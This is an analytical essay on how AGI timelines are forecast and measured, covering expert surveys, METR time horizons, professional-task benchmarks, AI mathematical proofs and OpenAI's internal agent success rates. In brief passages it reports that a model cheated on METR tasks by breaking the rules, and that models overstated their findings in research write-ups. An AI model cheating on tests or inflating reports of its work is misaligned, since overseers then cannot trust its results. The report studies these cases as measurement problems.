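The Forecasting Research Institute uses human judgment instead of old prizes and video games. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, as well as superforecasters, who have predicted accurately in geopolitical tournaments. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a median of 44 minutes for the time experts spent on a survey.

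For the survey of April and May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

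This is one of the most careful definitions of AGI used in a survey. It specifies the comparison class, the share of tasks, the price and the year. It leaves out physical work, which the 2023 respondents had to guess about. No one is going to test a system in every occupation, so the question is whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Panelists are therefore forecasting the opinion of a group whose members may read the definition loosely. A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, in which AI outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

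The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it did, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but that figure assumes AGI arrives this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Taking the midpoint between the years for 50% and 75% puts this at about 2057, so readers who miss the condition will place the overall median about seven years too early.

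The experts also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10. Their median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other combines medians. But they suggest that many experts think AI could transform society as much as agriculture did without first meeting this definition of AGI. An official who used the AGI date as a deadline for preparing could therefore be late.

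### When the question is about an event

The same panel also forecast when an AI will reach a much narrower milestone, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR's time horizon benchmark. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and members of the public said 2037.

Forecasters get feedback sooner on a narrow question than on one about AGI in 2050. Panelists predicted the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the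 year and close to the other two.

Narrow questions can also become hard to resolve. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, notes that METR's benchmark has saturated, meaning it has too few hard tasks to measure the best models well. An AI could therefore pass the eight-hour mark without anyone being able to confirm it.

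### Near-term forecasts are the most sensitive

In 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She guessed that within a couple of years AI would reach "adequacy", meaning it would be barely able to continue AI research without people. She expected parity, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, to take another couple of years. Changing the milestone from adequacy to parity therefore doubles her forecast from about two years to about four. The same two-year difference matters less in a longer forecast. It would add only 8% to the 24 years that researchers gave in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence.

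Forecasters can keep a milestone fixed and still change how they measure progress toward it. On 2 April 2026 AI Futures Project announced that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had several reasons, including faster growth in METR's time horizons. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of one doubling every four months, models would reach the lower target about six months sooner, which accounts for roughly a third of the change in his date.

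The following medians were the most recent available for each milestone, apart from the two from 2023, which are there for comparison.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | September 2027 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2028 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
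| Full automation of AI research and development | Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| General AI | Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | November 2030 |
| AGI, by vote of the panel | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
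| AGI, by vote of the panel | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2116 |

The spread reflects differences between forecasters as well as between definitions. Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the same organisation and use the same model and definition, yet their forecasts are two years apart. The superforecasters' answers better show how the choice of milestone affects the date, because the same group answered both questions in the same few weeks. They expected AI to complete day-long software tasks in 2028 and AGI to arrive about two decades later, in 2047.

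### What a list does to a date

Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires six properties at once, so an AI is less likely to meet the whole definition by a given year than to have any one of the properties.

If three conditions each have a 50% chance of being true by 2028 and are independent, the chance that all three will be true by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that one breakthrough brings all three or none, the chance is 50%. That is the maximum, because all three together can't be more likely than the least likely one.

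Real conditions usually fall in between, because they share causes. If AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each condition has an 80% chance of being met by 2028 in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow case, then each still has a 50% chance overall. The chance that all three are met is 51.2% in the fast case and 0.8% in the slow case, which averages to 26%.

The effect on dates can be large. Here the chance for each condition rises over time.

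| Year | Each condition | All three, if independent | All three, if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2030 | 70% | 34% | 70% |
| 2032 | 80% | 51% | 80% |

A forecaster with these beliefs has a median date of 2028 for each condition. If the conditions are independent, the median date for meeting all of them is about 2032. In that case, someone who finds each condition plausible by 2028 and concludes that all of them are likely to be met by then is about four years too early.

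If a definition lists six independent properties, each needs about an 89% chance of being met for the chance of meeting all six to reach 50%. But a longer list isn't always much harder to satisfy. Adding a condition that AI already meets doesn't delay the date, and AI nearly meets several of Amodei's, such as working through text, audio and video or reading faster than people. Intelligence and autonomy probably improve together, since the same advances in training tend to help both. The number of copies is more independent because it depends on the supply of chips. The date for powerful AI therefore depends mostly on one or two conditions, likely the requirements that it be more skilled than the best humans at every remote task and that it be able to work alone for weeks.

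Those clauses are also among the vaguest, which adds more uncertainty. Someone might give a 60% chance that AI will satisfy a generous reading of the definition by 2028 and a 10% chance that it will satisfy a strict one. If they think a judge is equally likely to use either reading, their forecast is 35%. Two people could both say 35% while expecting different things from AI, and two people who expect the same things could say 60% and 10% because they read the definition differently.

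A forecast of powerful AI is more informative when it gives a separate probability for each clause of the definition. A forecaster can start with the clause they expect to be met last, then estimate each of the others assuming the previous ones are met. For example, they might give a 50% chance that AI can work alone for weeks by 2028, an 80% chance that such a system also beats Nobel laureates in most fields, and, if both are true, a 90% chance that there are enough chips for millions of copies. Multiplying these gives a 36% chance of all three, without assuming that the clauses are independent. A critic who thinks chips will be scarce can change only the last number.

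## Tests: which parts of the definition can be measured

Forecasters need to know how close AI already is to meeting each clause of Amodei's definition before they can put a separate probability on it. Researchers have a well-developed test for autonomy, rougher tests for expert work and computer use, and almost none for some of the other clauses.

### Measuring autonomy in human hours

The best-known test of autonomy is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. An AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in ten minutes, because the horizon measures how long the work takes people.

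Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a few seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes about an hour. Making a trading-strategy testing tool run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

The researchers then timed skilled people, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

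Next, each AI attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each AI's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half.

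### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Since σ(*x*) reaches 0.8 when *x* is ln 4, or about 1.39, the 80% horizon is *h* × e^(−1.39/β). An AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

| Time a person needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
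| 20 minutes | 95% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 50 hours | 20% |

This AI's 80% horizon is two hours, a fifth of its ten-hour 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If β were 2 instead, success would fall more sharply around ten hours, and the 80% horizon would be five hours.

One possible explanation is that long tasks offer more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores this by analogy with radioactive decay. If every hour of work carried the same risk, the chance of success would halve with each additional ten hours, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, so something else must be involved.

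Much of the rest probably comes from differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. An employer who learned which tasks it always completes could rely on it far more than a 50% success rate suggests.

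Even an 80% success rate is probably too low to match the smart employee in the autonomy clause. METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99% success because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### A working week by late 2026

METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the AI can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved several of the hardest.

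METR enlarged its task set in January, but only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR was also more likely to have guessed the human times for the long tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, cheating made the horizon even harder to measure. It was about 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model broke the rules counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest seems the most relevant to Amodei's clause, since an employee who cheats hasn't done the job.

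METR replaced the old task set with a harder one in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

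If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is now about 7 to 10 hours. That would be close to the eight hours that the median superforecaster, surveyed in spring 2026, did not expect until 2028. On the same assumptions, and with the β from the example above, an AI with a 40-hour horizon would complete a three-week project a little over a quarter of the time. On this kind of task, AI therefore meets the "hours" and "days" of Amodei's clause, though not very reliably, and meets "weeks" only occasionally.

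The doubling time is also harder to interpret than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on the 228 older tasks, without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

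### An employee who already knows the job

METR's tasks have complete instructions and answers a computer can check, so they can't show whether an AI asks for clarification when it should, as the autonomy clause requires. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the tasks involve no collaboration with people or other AIs, set few limits on resources, and rarely penalize mistakes. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

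Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. The time horizon may therefore be a fair guide to how fast AI is becoming able to work unaided for longer in an office, even if it is a poor estimate of how long AI can do so now. But none of the tasks was as messy as the hardest real work, so progress could be slower there.

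A time horizon also depends on whose completion times it uses. METR's contractors were skilled but new to each task. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take someone who normally does the job between 27 and 96 minutes. METR recommends thinking of its horizons in terms of a new hire or a freelancer. Amodei's phrase "a smart employee" could mean either a new hire or someone who has worked there for years.

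Horizons outside software could be very different. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon for research work inside OpenAI and Google at minutes rather than hours.

### Expert work, one task or a whole project

No test of the intelligence clause compares AI with Nobel laureates. The nearest substitutes compare it with ordinary professionals. Two of the best known appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 and gave very different impressions of AI's abilities.

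OpenAI's GDPval tests an AI on tasks from professional jobs, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, and supplies the files needed. Experts in the occupation compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. At its release, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AIs on whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. At its release, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

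Both results can be right, because a freelance project may have many parts and one unusable part can spoil it. If a project has 20 requirements and an AI meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. An expert comparing two reports can forgive a flaw in one if the other has flaws too, but a client can't use an animation that won't open. The tests also cover different types of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video, 3D models and architectural drawings, which AI handled much worse.

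Those first results are now more than a year old, and OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. That is quick progress, but the gain alone doesn't show how the model compares with the professionals.

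Another newer test, Agents' Last Exam, covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. In mid-2026, OpenAI reported a record score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.1 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a version of the score that gives credit for partly finished work. Partial credit helps track improvement, but someone who wants to hand over a whole job needs to know how often the AI finishes it.

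Asking an AI the same question several times can reveal more than asking it once. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of analysis using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra tried each question five times and was right every time on 62.5% of them. An AI could get that result by having a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, or by always getting 62.5% of the questions right and always getting the rest wrong. The second AI would be easier to work with, because its users could learn which questions not to give it.

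### Using a computer

OSWorld 2.0 tests part of the interface clause by giving an AI tasks in ordinary software that it has to operate through the screen. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut the simulated time per task from roughly 75 minutes to 40.

An AI could score 100% on OSWorld 2.0 and still fail the interface clause, which requires it to be more skilled than the most capable humans in the world. The test measures how well an AI carries out set tasks, so a competent office worker and the world's best could get the same score. It also doesn't cover making videos, ordering materials or directing people.

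Whether AI meets the speed clause may depend on whether one times its reading and writing or the finished job. AI systems passed the lower limit of ten times human speed in reading and writing long ago. But METR finds that AI agents are typically only "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete successfully. Agents have to wait for web pages to load and for the programs they write to run. Amodei mentions both absorbing information and acting, so the finished job seems closer to what he meant.

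### Knowing when to stop and ask

A smart employee will usually admit not knowing something. Amodei doesn't mention this directly in his six properties, but his autonomy clause depends on it, because an AI that doesn't notice gaps in its knowledge won't ask for clarification when it needs to.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Google's models had lower rates, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

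The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, so it can differ greatly from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, giving about 12 wrong answers. Another knows only 40 and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest, giving between 6 and 7. The first model's hallucination rate is far higher, but about 13% of its answers are wrong, compared with 14% for the second, so a user who gets an answer is about equally likely to be misled by either.

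The rate is still useful for judging autonomy. When the first model lacks information, it usually invents something and continues, and it will lack information many times during a project lasting weeks. But trivia questions are only a proxy for recognizing missing information, because a model might answer "I don't know" when asked for a date and still miss a contradiction in a client's instructions.

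### Can AI do original research?

Scientific discovery is the most important ability in Amodei's definition, because he expects powerful AI to speed up biology and medicine. There are few tests of this ability, and they are expensive to run. Most of them cover AI research, where experiments need only a computer.

One of the clearest tests is Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

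In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a more open-ended problem. They gave the agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in unpublished work, and asked those researchers to judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the project's coauthors recorded their predictions before the agents started, which makes the result harder to reinterpret afterwards. But two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may favour their own way of answering it.

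METR has compared the cost of AI and human research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports results for six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

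METR calls the budget at which AI and people achieve equal gains the "expenditure horizon". Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best model was worth using only for small jobs. The comparison may be a little unfair to AI, because the models started from a record that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, while the estimate of human effort drew on the contest's whole history. The contest's organizer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

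The November update suggests that judgement is still the models' weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train AI by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard where nobody can check the answer quickly. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

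Mathematics is an exception to these disappointing results. AI has helped to solve some open problems, and proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's examples of what powerful AI could do. An open problem is in some ways an ideal test, because no solution can have leaked into the training data. But people hear mostly about the problems that AI solved, so a list of proofs doesn't give a success rate or show whether AI could have chosen those problems for itself.

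### High scores and what they leave open

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the advanced mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. These scores leave almost no room for improvement, so the tests can no longer measure progress. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often reach this point within two years of release.

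Even before then, a score may be hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares test scores with temperatures. One degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but a rise from 50% to 60% on a test may take much more or less improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. Scores can rank models without establishing how much better one is than another.

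Different tests can also rank the same models differently. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That score was the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's and five points below Claude Fable 5.1's. Astra did make large gains in programming, at a much lower cost per task than Fable 5.

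The software around a model can affect its test score as much as the model itself. MINT Research describes an ARC test in which the official set-up deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. When researchers let the model keep its reasoning and summarised older material instead of discarding it, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A model may therefore score low only because nobody has yet found the right way to run the test.

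Training can also make scores too high. When Epoch AI gave its research problem to two newer models, they did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but their training had already included the human method, so we can't tell from their results whether they would have invented it. To guard against this, researchers can keep problems secret or write new ones every month, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. That is easy enough for exam questions, but testing original research this way requires a steady supply of discoveries that people have made but not yet published.

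Researchers often test an easier ability than the one they want to measure. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives two examples. Chess looked like a good test of reasoning until a program could play it well by searching through moves. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliability that a lawyer needs. Both tests are good indicators for people, because people who can pass them usually have the other abilities too, but an AI can pass them without those abilities.

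Tests based on real work avoid that problem, but the work people pay for changes as AI improves. Second Thoughts considers measuring the share of freelance jobs on online marketplaces that AI can do. Clients will stop posting jobs once AI can do them, so the share might stay near zero however good AI becomes. The Remote Labor Index gets around this by using a fixed set of past projects, but these will gradually stop resembling the work that people are still paid for.

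### The clauses without a test

The scale clause has to be estimated rather than tested, and time horizons don't help with the estimate. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Millions of copies could complete a huge number of short jobs without being able to finish a single long one.

No standard test covers cooperation between copies at close to the scale Amodei describes. OpenAI sells a setting called "ultra" in which several GPT-5.6 agents divide up a task, so outsiders can compare a small team with a single agent. For example, they could give ten agents an hour each and one agent ten hours, and see whether the team or the single agent writes the better program. The results might not hold for a million copies, since large human organisations have problems that small teams don't.

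The tools clause has no general test either, since success with one brand of microscope would be weak evidence that an AI could operate factory machines or robots. Second Thoughts proposes a household test, in which a robot does the laundry in a home that neither it nor its developers have seen. That is harder than anything in Amodei's clause, which doesn't require the machines that AI controls to be good at tasks like laundry.

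The definition also includes writing an extremely good novel. Sales wouldn't show that an AI had done this, because people might buy the book mainly because an AI wrote it. That was the main reason people were interested in *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, which an AI program called Racter produced in 1984. Critics could read new novels by people and by AI without knowing which were which, much as GDPval's experts compare reports. But this would compare the AI only with the novelists who entered, and the critics would probably disagree about the winner.

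## AI in use in 2026, set against the definition

We can also use what AI has done for its users to judge Amodei's six clauses, including some that no test covers, and to check his 2024 forecast that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. By early December 2026, AI had clearly met part of his definition and clearly failed another part. Judging several of the remaining clauses requires figures that only the companies have.

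### Unsolved theorems

The best evidence concerns proving unsolved theorems, one of the examples in the intelligence clause. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of prime numbers. Claude failed, though it improved a longstanding bound on a related question. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

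The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

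Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. A person may also have come close to a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced an unfinished 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it.

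The Riemann hypothesis was one of many problems solved. In September an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for moving fluids can break down, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another famous problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", is still open. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, though they said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

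djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. One might suspect that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, since a fast enough search can turn one up without much insight. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

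For one release, the number of failed attempts is known too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of results that OpenAI published at once in early October. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported progress on 372 of them, or 9%. The model completely solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. That rate is better than it sounds, because specialists had left these problems open and each result used only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which costs very roughly $100 to $1,000.

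### Does mathematics carry over to other fields?

The intelligence clause requires AI to beat Nobel laureates in *most* relevant fields. Amodei names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, so AI would need to do this in three of the five if the list were complete. It meets the standard in mathematics, at least for problems that people have already posed, and there is a fair case that it does in programming. Biology, engineering and writing have no equivalent of Lean, a proof checker that can confirm a mathematical result overnight.

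Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and code. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* calls the results in physics mixed and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physics also depends on experiments to choose between mathematically sound theories.

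Biology depends on experiments even more. If an AI had a laureate-level idea about a disease in October, nobody would know by December whether it was right. The evidence outside mathematics may therefore be thin partly because it takes so long to collect. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI had made gains in biology, physics, finance and law similar to its gains in coding. But he was describing four years of progress, which doesn't show how close AI is to the level of a laureate.

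### Half a million lines in 11 days

Another of Amodei's examples is writing difficult codebases from scratch. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original was about 535,000 lines long, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, so the engineer can't have read most of it closely and presumably relied on automatic tests.

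GitHub also used AI to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, which Engineer's Codex published in November, the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

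Both projects started from a working program. Engineers translating one can run the old and new versions side by side, and any difference is probably a mistake. A program written from scratch has no earlier version to compare against, and much of the difficulty is deciding what it should do.

The Riemann proof is arguably a better example of a new codebase, since Lean proofs are programs. It also shows how much unnecessary code a correct program can contain. Alpöge said it was "full of garbage obviously", and Defector reports that it soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, and with extreme compression to 76,000, so more than 98% of the original was unnecessary. That matters little in a proof, which only has to be correct, but it would be a problem for a company that had to maintain such a program for ten years.

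All three projects lasted more than a week, which is long enough for the autonomy clause, but each had a person in charge. Amodei allows his smart employee to ask for clarification, so having a supervisor doesn't automatically disqualify the AI. Whether it meets the clause depends on how often the supervisor had to step in, and OpenAI has published figures on that for its own research.

### What OpenAI counted

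In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure progress, the company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task that researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Tasks with an unclear outcome were left out. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that the classifier estimated would take a person four to eight hours.

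OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method to estimate how often agents succeeded without any intervention.

| Task | Unaided success | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 46%, up from 23% in March | October |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 35%, up from 13% in March | October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | August to October |
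| Launching training runs | 35% | August to October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | August to October |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they became better at picking suitable tasks, success rates would rise even with the same model.

These figures are much lower than METR's tests would suggest. In November, the best models METR tested had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. If success falls with task length as gradually as in the earlier example of METR's curve, such models should complete about 84% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks of roughly that length, and OpenAI's two figures together imply a 50% horizon of only two to three hours.

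Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since real assignments have vaguer instructions than METR's. Another part may come from human help, because nobody can step in during a METR test, while a researcher who sees an agent drifting may correct it before finding out whether it would have recovered. Some interventions may also have been answers to reasonable questions, which Amodei's clause permits. The true figure for his purposes is probably between the two.

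OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas came from, Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Those who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. About two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything.

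The best people are still better than AI at an important part of AI research, which is remote work. AI therefore fails the strictest sentence in Amodei's interface clause, which requires more skill than the most capable humans at every remote task. One of the researchers had no confidence that this lead would last.

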